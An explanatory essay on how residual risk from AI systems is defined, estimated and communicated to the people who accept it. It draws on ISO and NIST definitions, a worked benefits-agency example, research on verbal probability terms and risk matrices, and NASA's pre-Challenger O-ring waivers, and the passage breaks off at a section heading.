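# Communicating residual risk from AI systems to the people who must accept it

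## What residual risk is and what it means to accept it

Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has put its safeguards in place. The idea comes from general risk management and is much older than concern about AI. Safeguards reduce harm but seldom eliminate it. A hospital that adopts an AI system to read scans will have tested it, restricted its use and perhaps assigned a doctor to check its output. Some chance of harm remains, and somebody has to decide whether to use the system anyway, a decision risk managers call risk acceptance.

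The person who decides whether to accept the risk has rarely tested the system. Usually he or she reads a summary that other people wrote, which may be just a single word such as "low". The people the system could harm may never see the summary.

### The definitions

The standard definition of residual risk is "risk remaining after risk treatment". It comes from ISO 31073:2022, the risk vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces unchanged. Treatment means any process that modifies a risk: dropping the activity, removing the source of danger, making harm less likely or less severe, sharing the risk with someone else, or knowingly keeping it. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the ISO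 definition and adds that residual risk "directly impacts end users or affected individuals and communities". The addition is useful because ISO wrote its vocabulary for "risks faced by organizations", so someone who read only the ISO text could take residual risk to mean the company's own exposure to lawsuits, fines and lost customers.

NIST gives a second definition in *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter that lists what organisations should achieve. It describes residual risks as "the sum of all unmitigated risks", which does not quite agree with ISO's wording. If a safeguard stops nine harms in ten, the tenth is residual risk in ISO's sense, but an organisation could argue that it has mitigated this risk and so has nothing "unmitigated" to report. NIST is revising the framework and could easily fix this, but ISO's wording is safer until it does.

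Risk managers often call the risk before safeguards "inherent risk". A decision-maker who sees only the residual risk figure cannot tell how much it depends on the safeguards.

The ISO vocabulary notes that residual risk "can contain unidentified risk". But ISO defines risk acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk", and nobody can make that decision about a risk that has not been identified. The person who signs therefore accepts only the identified risks. For the rest, an organisation can prepare to respond when a new risk comes to light, as NIST recommends, and the person who signs can acknowledge that surprises are likely. With some AI systems, the unidentified part may be large. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) discusses robots that go on learning after release, whose designers can imagine future situations but cannot know how probable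 they are.

ISO and NIST disagree about whether transferred risk is residual. ISO treats "risk sharing", through insurance or another contract, as a form of treatment, so on a strict reading a risk that a company has transferred to an insurer is no longer part of its residual risk. NIST's *Manage*, part of a companion playbook of suggested actions, counts both accepted and transferred risks as residual, because they may still affect the people who buy or use the system. It advises organisations to record which risks they accepted, transferred or barely mitigated. NIST's approach is better because insurance only shifts the financial cost. If an AI system wrongly stops a man's disability payments, a policy may cover the agency's legal costs, but he will still have gone without the money for his rent.

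### A worked example

Suppose a benefits agency buys an AI system that decides 2 million claims a year, and 1 decision in 1,000 would wrongly cut off someone's payments if nobody stepped in. That makes 2,000 harms a year before safeguards. Staff review the decisions before they take effect and catch 90% of the harmful ones:

2,000,000 × 1/1,000 × (1 − 0.90) = 200 harms a year

If the reviewers catch only 60% instead of 90%, the last factor rises from 0.10 to 0.40, and 800 harms remain. The residual harm quadruples when the catch rate falls by a third because it depends on the share that reviewers miss. When safeguards are strong, small errors in the catch rate change the estimate proportionally more. If reviewers catch 98% rather than 99%, the number of remaining harms doubles from 20 to 40.

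The figure of 200 is therefore only as reliable as the assumption about the reviewers. The ISO vocabulary includes a note that controls "do not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect", and NIST warns that measurements from a controlled setting may differ from the risks that emerge in operation. Two million claims a year is about 5,500 a day, of which five or six would do harm. Reviewers who caught 90% of the bad cases in a trial, where the organisers had added extra ones, might catch a much smaller share when almost every claim they open is fine.

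A spot check would not settle the matter quickly either. If reviewers catch 90% of harmful decisions, about 1 in 10,000 of the decisions they let through is harmful; if they catch 60%, about 4 in 10,000 are. An auditor who rechecks 10,000 of these decisions should expect to find one harmful decision at the 90% rate and four at the 60% rate, but finding two would be roughly as likely at either rate. Planting 200 cases known to be harmful in the reviewers' ordinary work would be far more informative, since they would catch about 180 at the 90% rate and about 120 at the 60% rate.

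A count of harms also leaves out how bad each one is. Two hundred evictions are worse than two hundred payments that arrive a week late. Van Lier and colleagues want any assessment to cover the vulnerability of the people exposed, how long the effects last, whether they can be reversed, and whether several minor risks could add up to a serious one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that AI developers tend to decide on risks one at a time under their safety frameworks, and that criteria for the total risk are often absent or implicit. If the agency's system had ten separate faults that each left 200 harms a year, ten people could each accept a "low" risk without anyone considering the total of 2,000 harms.

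### What a meaningful acceptance contains

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act under delegated authority, describes how acceptance can become disconnected from the evidence behind it. An executive accepts a risk in summary form, and an operator later encounters the same risk as "an ambiguous system state". In the benefits agency, the director has accepted a "low" residual risk. Months later, a reviewer opens a rejected claim with a thin explanation and has to guess whether the risk the director accepted includes cases like this.

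An acceptance that could help the reviewer would start by stating the risk and how uncertain it is. For example, "between 200 and 800 harms a year, depending mainly on reviewers whose catch rate we have measured once" gives the director something to decide about, while "200 harms a year" leaves out the uncertainty. She must also be able to refuse. If the launch will go ahead whatever she thinks, her signature records only that she received a document.

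The person accepting a residual risk needs a reason to accept it. *Risk acceptance*, guidance from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy on approving robots and autonomous systems, notes that some regulatory regimes supply clear criteria, such as reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", while others may call for a more ad hoc justification. NIST does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable and leaves that to organisations, sectors and regulators, but it does ask organisations to show that a system's residual risk stays within their tolerance. That test is meaningful only if an organisation sets its tolerance before it sees the residual risk, because otherwise it could choose a limit that lets any system pass.

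Conditions tie the decision to the assumption it depends on. Suppose the director will tolerate at most 300 harms a year. The reviewers must then catch at least 85% of harmful decisions, so she can require a monthly test with planted cases and order the agency to suspend automatic rejections if the catch rate drops below 85%. These conditions also give the reviewer with the puzzling claim a rule to follow.

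Finally, the acceptance should expire. ISO makes accepted risks subject to monitoring and review, and van Lier and colleagues argue that a residual risk is acceptable only while its assessment stays open to change. They give the example of playground equipment that was safe when it was installed but has begun to burn children as summers get hotter. The director's approval might lapse after six months or when the vendor replaces the model, whichever comes first.

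### Authority, owner, adviser and bearer

A decision of this kind involves four roles, which organisations often blur. The acceptance authority is the person or body entitled to say yes or no on the organisation's behalf. ISO has no separate term for this role and defines only the risk owner, the "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage risk". In the agency, that would be the head of claims, who hires the reviewers and watches their results. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, combines the two roles by having the risk owner or duty holder decide whether to accept a residual risk or spend more on reducing it. In a small firm that may be unavoidable. But the head of claims also has a backlog to clear, so it makes some sense to have someone without that pressure decide whether 200 harms a year is tolerable.

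The adviser assesses the risk and describes it to the authority. Microsoft's safety framework for advanced models is one example of this division. As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes it, the company's executive officers for AI governance, "or their delegates", receive test documentation with a recommendation and make the final decision. That evaluation scored the company at 75% for having clearly defined risk owners, but noted that the framework doesn't identify them more specifically than this. The recommendation sets out the case that the model's risk is now low or medium and that its benefits outweigh any residual risk. The officers therefore receive an argument for deployment, and unless someone also has the job of writing the argument against, they must work that out for themselves. NIST asks that executive leadership take responsibility for such decisions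 without specifying which executive, whereas US defence rules specify the rank.

The risk bearer is the person who would suffer the harm. In *Ethical risk for AI*, Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) distinguish between the people who decide about a risk, those who benefit from it and those who are exposed to it. One person can be all three, like a driver who chooses to speed. A benefit claimant is exposed to the risk and may gain something from quicker decisions, but has no say in whether the risk is taken. Douglas and colleagues hold that the decision-maker has ethical duties towards people who depend on them in this way, because without such duties the relationship becomes one of domination. ISO defines "risk tolerance" as an organisation's or interested party's readiness "to bear the residual risk", which fits this case awkwardly because, in the agency, one party is ready to accept the risk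 and another bears it.

### Why acceptance does not make a risk acceptable

Van Lier and colleagues, following the philosopher Behnam Taebi, distinguish social acceptance from ethical acceptability. A technology is socially accepted when an organisation, a market or a majority goes along with it, but whether it is ethically acceptable depends on whether anyone can justify its risk. People may go along with a technology because they lack information or have no realistic alternative. The agency might cite the claimants' continued applications for benefits as evidence that the public accepts the system, but a claimant can hardly take a claim to a rival agency. People may also refuse a technology whose risks are small, fairly spread and well worth taking.

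Van Lier and colleagues argue that whether a residual risk is justified depends on its size, who bears it, who has the power to accept it and who can obtain protection or redress. By that standard, 200 wrongful cut-offs spread across all claimants, with a quick appeal, could be easier to defend than 100 that all fall on people who cannot read the appeal form. The paper sets no threshold, and people can disagree about what it means to reduce a risk "as far as reasonably possible", which is the paper's test. Van Lier and colleagues also point out that neither NIST nor the EU's AI Act defines "acceptable", even though the Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to judge the residual risk acceptable.

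### The problem of many hands

All of this assumes that someone identifiable accepts the risk. The political theorist Dennis Thompson explained in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) why this assumption often fails in government. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. He called this the problem of many hands. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, restates her account of why software is so prone to the problem. No single person in a company answers for every development decision. Separate groups write separate parts and use outside code, programs depend on other programs, and hardware can fail as well. Machine learning adds to the problem because developers often start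 from a model that many people at another company built.

Suppose the benefits agency never appoints its director to decide. A developer at the vendor measures the model, finds that 1 decision in 1,000 would do harm, and thinks this is tolerable because people will review the output. A tester runs a trial with experienced reviewers and reports that 200 harms a year would remain if live review works as well as it did in the trial. The product manager has room for one line, so he writes "residual risk low with human review" and approves the release, expecting the customer to judge the risk to its own claimants. The agency's purchasing official reads "low", assumes the vendor has already dealt with the question, and hires half as many reviewers as the trial used. They catch 60% of the harmful decisions, and 800 people a year wrongly lose their payments.

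Nobody in this chain accepted 800 harms. The developer accepted an error rate, the manager a product and the official a purchase, while the tester only gave advice. The manager cut the tester's essential proviso when shortening the sentence. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls the general pattern "accountability fragmentation", in which each firm in a supply chain builds in risks that the final user may not know about, and some risks arise only from the way the parts interact. The 800 harms come from the vendor's error rate combined with the agency's staffing, so neither organisation's own paperwork would reveal them. Some official guidance may encourage this fragmentation. NIST writes that all the parties involved "share responsibilities" for a trustworthy system, which is a reasonable ideal but doesn't much help a claimant who wants to know whom to ask.

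Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, thinks that individuals are excused too easily in such cases. The manager might plead that anyone in his job would have cut the sentence, but Thompson replies that this excuse would also clear every possible replacement, leaving no one responsible. The official might plead that she did not know. Ignorance excuses people only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent, and she is still responsible because she should have expected mistakes of this kind. Thompson also rejects blaming only the organisation, because that treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent. Yet inquiries often avoid naming people. He gives the example of the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which declined to assign individual blame. One of its co-chairs said later that a list of bad actors "would have blown the commission apart".

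Yet Thompson concedes that everyone's fair share of blame does not add up to the harm done. Cutting a clause from a summary is a small fault, but 800 lost incomes are a great harm. For the future, he proposes that an organisation name particular people to oversee how it makes such decisions, so that if the process fails again, everyone knows who had the duty to fix it. These overseers must be independent and know the organisation well, and Thompson admits that the two requirements conflict. In the agency, the head of claims knows the most about how the reviewers really work but also has the most to lose if they slow down.

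## Experiments on how decision-makers read statements of risk

In the benefits agency, an official read the word "low", assumed that the vendor had dealt with the problem, and hired too few reviewers. Researchers have studied such misreadings for decades, mostly in intelligence, climate science and medicine. They usually give different people different descriptions of the same risk and compare what those people understand or decide. Many of the participants were students or members of the public, but in a few studies they were military officers and civilian officials, who are more like the people who must accept risks.

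### Words for probability

Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, discovered by accident that people who agree on the wording of a risk can have very different odds in mind. In March 1951 he and his colleagues on the board that drew up US national intelligence estimates reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked what odds they meant. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the other man, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their figures ran from 20% to 80%.

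The board members had agreed on a phrase but had different probabilities in mind. Similarly, five people who approve a release because its residual risk is "low" could each be accepting a different risk, and nobody will find out unless someone asks for a number. Kent thought writers were partly to blame, because they look for an expression that sounds definite but "absolves us completely of the responsibility".

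His remedy was a chart of five terms, from "almost certain" (about 93%) through "probable" (about 75%) to "almost certainly not" (about 7%). Some colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought this gave language a bogus precision, and he gave up hope of printing the chart in every estimate. He conceded that many readers are poets too, and may misunderstand even a careful writer. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, another CIA article, describes a survey that found general agreement on what "probable" meant and much disagreement about other terms.

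Kent also mentions that his office once had to produce tables based largely on guesswork. In case someone separated the tables from the warnings, the office printed across them in red that nobody should use them without the full cautionary text. A warning like that would have helped the benefits agency, because the vendor's product manager would have found it harder to cut than the tester's proviso.

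The best-known misreading of a risk phrase preceded the failed Bay of Pigs invasion. In early 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, assessed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro. Their *Military Evaluation of the Cuban Plan* gave it "a fair chance of ultimate success". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that the chiefs had privately agreed on a probability of about 30%. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the evaluation, said the chiefs expected readers to take "fair chance" as "not too good", but President Kennedy took it as favourable.

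The 30% figure comes from Peter Wyden's 1979 book, published after Gray had had many years to regret the wording, and does not appear in the memo's conclusions. In those conclusions, the chiefs described the logistics as "marginal at best" and warned that the Cuban army could eventually crush the landing unless there was a popular uprising or reinforcements arrived. Anyone who read all 17 conclusions would have had good reason to worry. But the phrase "fair chance" didn't show how much weight the chiefs had given these problems, and a hurried reader could easily have taken it as a summary of the whole assessment.

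### Words with numbers beside them

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) measured such misreadings in an experiment, reported in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, defines each of its probability terms by a numerical range. "Very likely" means more than 90%, for example, and "very unlikely" less than 10%. The researchers recruited 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois, 60% of them students. Each read 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, a few of them altered, and gave the probability they thought the scientists had intended. One group had no guidance, a second could open the panel's table of definitions at any time, and two more saw a numerical range beside each term. The medians below pool the first two groups together and the last two together.

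| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median reading, words only | Median reading, range beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers in the text, the median reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability. With numbers, the share of best guesses outside the official range fell from 53% to 41%, so many people still misread a term even with its meaning in front of them. The researchers had reworded four of the six sentences that used the low-probability terms, which produced some awkward double negatives. These may have confused a few people, although they found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

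A later survey by Budescu's team covered more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news digest, reports that 27% of them read the terms as the panel intended, rising to 40% among people who also saw the numbers. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reports that most people took "very likely" to mean around 70%.

In these studies, readers interpreted every term as closer to the middle of the scale than intended. Residual risks usually have low probabilities, so readers may overestimate those described as "very unlikely". Their reading of a risk label such as "very low", which the AI company Anthropic has used for its own models, is harder to predict because the label combines probability with severity and readers can't tell how much each contributed. The purchasing official took "low" to mean that the risk needed no more thought.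 Budescu's volunteers could not have shown that reaction because they had no decision to make.

An organisation that wants to keep its labels could at least define them to match ordinary usage. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, built word scales from evidence about how people already understood the words. Readers understood these scales better than the official ones of the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and UK Defence Intelligence. A company could do the same by asking its executives what "low" means to them before defining it.

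Friedman, Baker and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made about world events between 2011 and 2015, and rounded the percentages to match common verbal scales. The rounded forecasts were less accurate, so the finer distinctions had contained real information. In geopolitics, this is good evidence against the usual objection that numbers suggest more precision than anyone has. It is weaker evidence for estimates of AI risk, because the forecasters answered questions with clear outcomes, whereas someone who estimates the chance of a rare AI failure may wait years to learn whether the estimate was any good.

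### Numbers in front of officials

A related worry is that leaders will find a number so authoritative that they act on weak evidence. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this with 407 national security officials at two US military colleges, most of them officers at about the rank of colonel, and with a larger group of online volunteers. Participants read short fictional proposals and rated their support for going ahead on a seven-point scale. In one version of a hostage rescue proposal, some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a compound in Syria, while others read that there was a 65% chance they were there.

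People's support for the proposals fell when the proposals used percentages, so the numbers did not make them bolder. The average drop was 0.45 points among 1,458 online volunteers. In a group of 199 officials who read only the hostage story, support fell from 5.33 to 4.52, and preference for waiting for more information rose from 3.14 to 4.11.

The main group of 208 officials also read about a drone strike and military aid, and their support fell by an average of only 0.10 across all the proposals, which could easily be chance. Among the other officials, who read their own version of the hostage story, support fell by 0.92. Both groups became more cautious about the same rescue, but there is little sign that numbers changed officials' minds about anything else.

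Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the extra caution came from more careful thought or from a dislike of numbers. It may also have come from how officers understood the word "unlikely". The hostage story described civilian casualties as "unlikely" in one version and put the chance at 35% in the other. An older survey of the research, which the paper uses elsewhere, found that people typically take "unlikely" to mean about 16%. If officers read it that way, the word understated the risk by about half, and they were right to be more cautious when given the number.

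The same paper also reports a possible drawback of percentages for people who write summaries. In a second experiment, participants judged the chances that 35 statements about foreign affairs were true, using either percentages or seven fixed phrases. The researchers scored each answer by the squared gap between the probability and the truth. Officials who used percentages did 14% worse than those who used phrases, mainly because they gave more extreme answers. The loss was concentrated among the weakest estimators, and the better half of the participants did about equally well either way.

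Putting risk into words does not correct overconfidence, though. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected over 60,000 judgments from 1,894 officials from more than forty countries and found similar biases whether they answered in words or in numbers. Statements they rated 90% likely to be true were true only 58% of the time. If a similarly overconfident adviser told the agency's director that he was 90% sure the reviewers would perform as planned, she would infer a one-in-ten chance of trouble when the real chance was about four in ten.

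Two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence. Any organisation has time to try this with the people who write its risk summaries. Keeping a record of their past estimates would be better still, because the director could then see how often her adviser's "90% sure" estimates were right.

### Relative risk and framing

Suppose a filter cuts a chatbot's rate of dangerous answers from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. The developer can truthfully say that the filter halves the risk, or that it prevents one dangerous answer in every 10,000. A Cochrane review by Akl, Oxman and colleagues (2011) pooled 35 studies that compared such descriptions in medicine. People understood the relative and absolute versions about equally well, but they thought the relative reduction was larger and found it more persuasive. At a million answers a day, the filtered chatbot would still give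 100 dangerous ones, yet "halves the risk" would also be true of a cut from 2 in 10 to 1 in 10. The phrase is therefore almost useless to someone who has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

A writer can also present the same figure positively or negatively. The agency could tell its director that 99.99% of its decisions are free of wrongful cut-offs, or that 200 people a year will wrongly lose their payments. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a paper on structured safety arguments for advanced AI, advises people who brief government executives to state the chance that harm will happen, because the positive version may encourage risk-taking. The paper bases this advice on general behavioural economics and does not test it on executives. The advice is sensible for a summary meant to describe residual risk, but the negative version can also sway the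 reader. The simplest protection is to give the number of people harmed next to the number of people served.

### Stated uncertainty and trust

Advisers sometimes leave out a range because they fear it will make them look incompetent. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether this fear is justified in five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Some participants read a plain figure on a subject such as migration, while others read the same figure with a range or a verbal statement that it was uncertain. A numerical range made people less confident in the figure, as it should, but did not make them lose trust in its source, according to AI Impacts' *Paper Summary*. Any loss of trust came mostly from the verbal statements.

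In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) tested figures about COVID-19 in an international survey of 10,519 people. Giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number but did not change trust in its source, while saying only vaguely that uncertainty existed could lower both. The choice of words can also do harm. *How the UN's language around climate change risks is 'eroding' public trust* (2025), a news report, describes a University of Essex survey of more than 4,000 UK residents in which certain IPCC terms made scientists seem "divided" and their predictions implausible.

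This is a reason to state a residual risk as a range, such as "200 to 800 harms a year", rather than as a single figure with a vague warning. However, these experiments were about what the public thinks of official statistics. An employee whose boss wants to launch on Monday may be right that a wide range will be unwelcome, even if the boss would still trust the employee.

### Risk matrices and the people who fill them in

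Many organisations summarise risk in a matrix, a grid of probability against severity with each cell coloured, usually green, yellow or red. Executives often see only the colour. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) argues that the scores in these grids rely heavily on intuition when the subject is AI. Teams tend towards optimism, stick too closely to the first estimate they hear, and look for evidence that supports what they already believe. They also know that a high score could delay the launch. Translating the result for executives adds more subjectivity.

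Murphy and Matthews drew their evidence on these biases from general research on judgment and organisations, and did not measure how often AI teams make such mistakes. Friedman's study of officials suggests that the worry about overconfidence, at least, is justified.

Louis Cox, a risk analyst, made a more basic criticism in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Even if every estimate is correct, the grid can put risks in the wrong order. Take a simple matrix that scores probability and severity from 0 to 1 and splits each at 0.5. Risks above 0.5 on both are red, risks below it on both are green, and the rest are yellow. Now compare two risks by multiplying probability by severity, which gives the expected harm:

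- Risk A: 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36, red
- Risk B: 0.45 × 0.95 = 0.43, yellow

The matrix ranks A above B, although B has the larger expected harm. B, the yellow risk, is also by far the more severe of the two, so the mistake is even more serious for people who think that multiplying probability by severity gives too little weight to the worst outcomes.

A single colour can also cover a wide range of expected harm. A risk at (0.51, 0.51) has an expected harm of 0.26 and one at (1, 1) has an expected harm of 1, yet both are red. An executive who has approved several red risks may not notice that the latest is nearly four times as large as the others. Adding more cells makes these errors smaller but cannot remove them all, because the cells have straight edges and the lines of equal expected harm are curved.

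Cox showed that matrices can do worse than chance when the more probable harms are the milder ones, which is common in practice. Suppose that probability and severity always add up to 0.75. A risk with probability 0.375 and severity 0.375 is green and has an expected harm of 0.14. A risk with probability 0.70 and severity 0.05 is yellow and has an expected harm of 0.035. Every yellow risk in this example has a smaller expected harm than every green one, so a manager who dealt with the yellow risks first would do worse than one who chose at random.

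Real risks seldom fall on such a neat line, and many people who use matrices never meant to calculate with them. The case for the matrix is that it gets people to talk. A product manager, an engineer and a lawyer can fill one in together in an afternoon without any statistics, and they have to think about probability and severity separately. If the engineer puts a fault in the bottom left corner and the lawyer puts it in the top right, they have found a disagreement they might otherwise have discovered only after launch.

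This is a good reason to use a matrix in a meeting, but not to send the finished grid to the person who accepts the risk. The colours leave out the discussion, which is the valuable part. That person needs the estimates behind each colour and any disagreement the meeting did not settle.

Murphy and Matthews would replace the intuitive scores with 64 factors that an assessor can check. For example, the assessor asks whether anyone has tested the system for bias and how often such incidents have happened before, instead of guessing how likely bias is. This should make it harder to award a convenient score. But the method adds the factors up, so good marks for documentation could offset a serious weakness elsewhere, and the executive would again see only the total.

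### What "no failures found" means

A summary may report that testers found no failures. Readers can easily take this to mean that the system does not fail, but its meaning depends on how many tests there were. If a system fails in a fraction p of cases and the tests are independent, the chance of getting through 10,000 of them without a failure is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 10,000 times. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians set this chance at 5%:

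(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/10,000

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, more than 95 out of 100 such test runs would include at least one failure. For any large number of tests without a failure, the bound is about 3 divided by that number, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

An upper bound of 3 failures in 10,000 uses allows up to 300 failures a day at a million uses a day, even though the rate sounds small. The true number could also be zero, because the bound is not an estimate. Lowering it takes a lot of testing. Supporting a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the figure some NASA managers gave for the space shuttle, would take about 300,000 flights without an accident.

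The calculation also assumes that the testers notice every failure and that the tests are independent. If the testers spot only half the failures, the bound doubles to 6 in 10,000, or 600 failures a day. If the 10,000 tests are 100 situations with 100 slight rewordings each, the system may respond the same way to every rewording of a situation. If it does, the testers have little more than 100 independent results, and the upper bound rises to about 3 in 100.

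Above all, the tests must resemble real use. Ten thousand polite questions written by the developer's staff provide almost no evidence of how the system will respond to a user who spends an evening trying to get around the safeguards, and no formula can correct for this. A useful summary would therefore read something like "no failures in 10,000 requests sampled from last month's users, which is compatible with up to 300 failures a day, and we have not tested deliberate misuse". This is longer than "no failures found", but the person who signs can see from it how much could still go wrong and what nobody has checked.

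### From students and officers to executives

Two recent experiments looked at how people read information about AI risk, but neither shows how executives, board members or senior officials would react. *RiskRAG* (2025) tested a tool that writes risk reports for AI models. Participants read one of its reports and a conventional one, and drafted an email afterward. They rated the tool's reports as clearer, more reliable and better at prioritizing risks. In one of these tests, every participant was a man under 40 in a non-managerial technical job in the US. Such people might well write a summary for an executive, but they don't usually accept the risk. Readers may also like a report without making better decisions because of it.

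*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) is about people who use language models for health questions. Messages about the risks lowered their trust in the models but did not make them more confident about when to rely on one. Examples made the dangers more concrete but sometimes misled participants. One read that an AI had mentioned a user's age and concluded that it was secretly collecting data. The findings on trust and confidence should worry anyone who writes warnings for executives, because a director who becomes generally suspicious of a system is no better at deciding whether a particular launch should go ahead, and under what conditions.

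Some of the older findings probably apply to technology executives. Kent's board consisted of professionals who had argued over every word, yet they still disagreed widely about what their wording meant. The Cochrane review included health professionals as well as patients. Friedman's officials had spent their careers dealing with uncertainty, but they were about as overconfident as online volunteers who took the same survey.

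The effect of numbers on decisions is harder to apply to executives. In the 2017 experiments, officials and online volunteers reacted in broadly similar ways, but only the volunteers became reliably more cautious across proposals. Also, none of the experiments reproduced the pressure on an executive, who has much more at stake than someone rating a hypothetical rescue and may be thinking about a bonus or a competitor's launch date.

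Organisations can also correct individuals' mistakes, or overcorrect them. Friedman (2025) cites a study that found 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian government intelligence unit to be underconfident. The analysts had written them as part of their jobs, whereas Friedman's own participants answered a survey alone. An executive can also question the person who wrote the summary. When the head of the planning staff questioned Kent, the answer exposed a disagreement that the board had missed.

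A decision-maker can ask what a risk term such as "low" means only if she can reach the person who wrote it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that policymakers have limited access to information about how AI developers test their systems and how well the safeguards work. An agency that buys a model may be in a similar position. Its director can ask her own staff what "low" means, but they may have copied the word from the vendor.

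A company could find out fairly cheaply how its executives read risk summaries. It could give half of them a summary that calls the risk "low" and the other half one that gives a numerical range, then ask each how many people the system would harm in a year and whether they would approve the system. If the estimates in the first group ran from 20 to 2,000, the company would know that "low" was too vague to base an approval on.

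## The space shuttle: accepted risks before Challenger and Columbia

NASA's space shuttle programme had a much stricter system for accepting risk than the imaginary benefits agency. Engineers rated each critical part by what would happen if it failed, and managers needed a signed waiver to fly a part that broke the design rules. In reviews before every flight, contractors certified their equipment to NASA's project managers (Level III), who certified it to the programme manager (Level II), who answered to the head of space flight at headquarters (Level I). Yet Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke apart during re-entry on 1 February 2003. Each accident killed seven people and began with a fault that NASA had already examined and accepted.

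### A backup that might not work

The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built from steel segments. At each joint between segments, two rubber O-rings held back the hot gas, the second as a backup to the first. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) traces NASA's records of this joint. In November 1980, NASA rated it "1R", meaning that a failure could kill the crew but that a backup existed. In the same entry, engineers noted that the joint flexed as pressure rose. Above about 40% of maximum pressure, nobody knew whether the second ring would still seal.

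More tests led the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, to remove the "R" in December 1982. The programme's rules required a backup, so the joint now needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, an official at NASA headquarters, signed it in March 1983, a week before the next launch.

The signature showed who had accepted the risk, but not what they thought they were accepting. Glynn Lunney, then the programme manager, testified that he had assumed the second ring would work except when the parts fit together badly. Marshall's booster managers believed the same, but nobody wrote this into the rating or the waiver. Weeks recalled that everyone considered the boosters "one of the least worrisome things" in the programme. Some documents still listed the joint as 1R long after the change.

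### The waived constraint

The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the second flight, in November 1981, it burned 0.053 inches into one, and nobody reported this to the headquarters review for the next flight. More damage followed in February 1984. Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. NASA kept flying on that margin of about 5%, though later tests suggested that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal.

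In January 1985 a shuttle launched after record cold in Florida, with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C). Gas blew past the first O-ring in four joints, two between booster segments and one at each booster's nozzle. Marshall's managers received an 18-page analysis with a warning that low temperature made this more likely. For the headquarters review, someone cut the analysis to a single chart that left out temperature. The chart listed the risk as acceptable partly because of "redundancy", although NASA had stopped rating the joint as redundant two years earlier.

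In June 1985, inspectors opened a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the first of its two O-rings had never sealed. Hot gas had eroded that ring by 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum, and had begun to erode the second. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a launch constraint, which by Marshall's definition stood until engineers fixed the problem or showed that it would not recur. He then waived it for six flights in a row. Mulloy explained that a constraint obliged him to "address" the problem at each review, which he did by checking that the latest damage was within past experience. The problem report on the joints between booster segments, one of which later failed and destroyed Challenger, listed no constraint.

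NASA's rules required Marshall to tell Level II about launch constraints, but it did not. In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to help clear old entries from its list of problems. Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring entry, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. When the commission asked Brian Russell of Thiokol why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff marked the problem closed five days before Challenger's launch. Mulloy called this a mistake and said that the constraint still applied, but because of the closure, Challenger flew without any record of a constraint or a waiver.

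### The night before the launch

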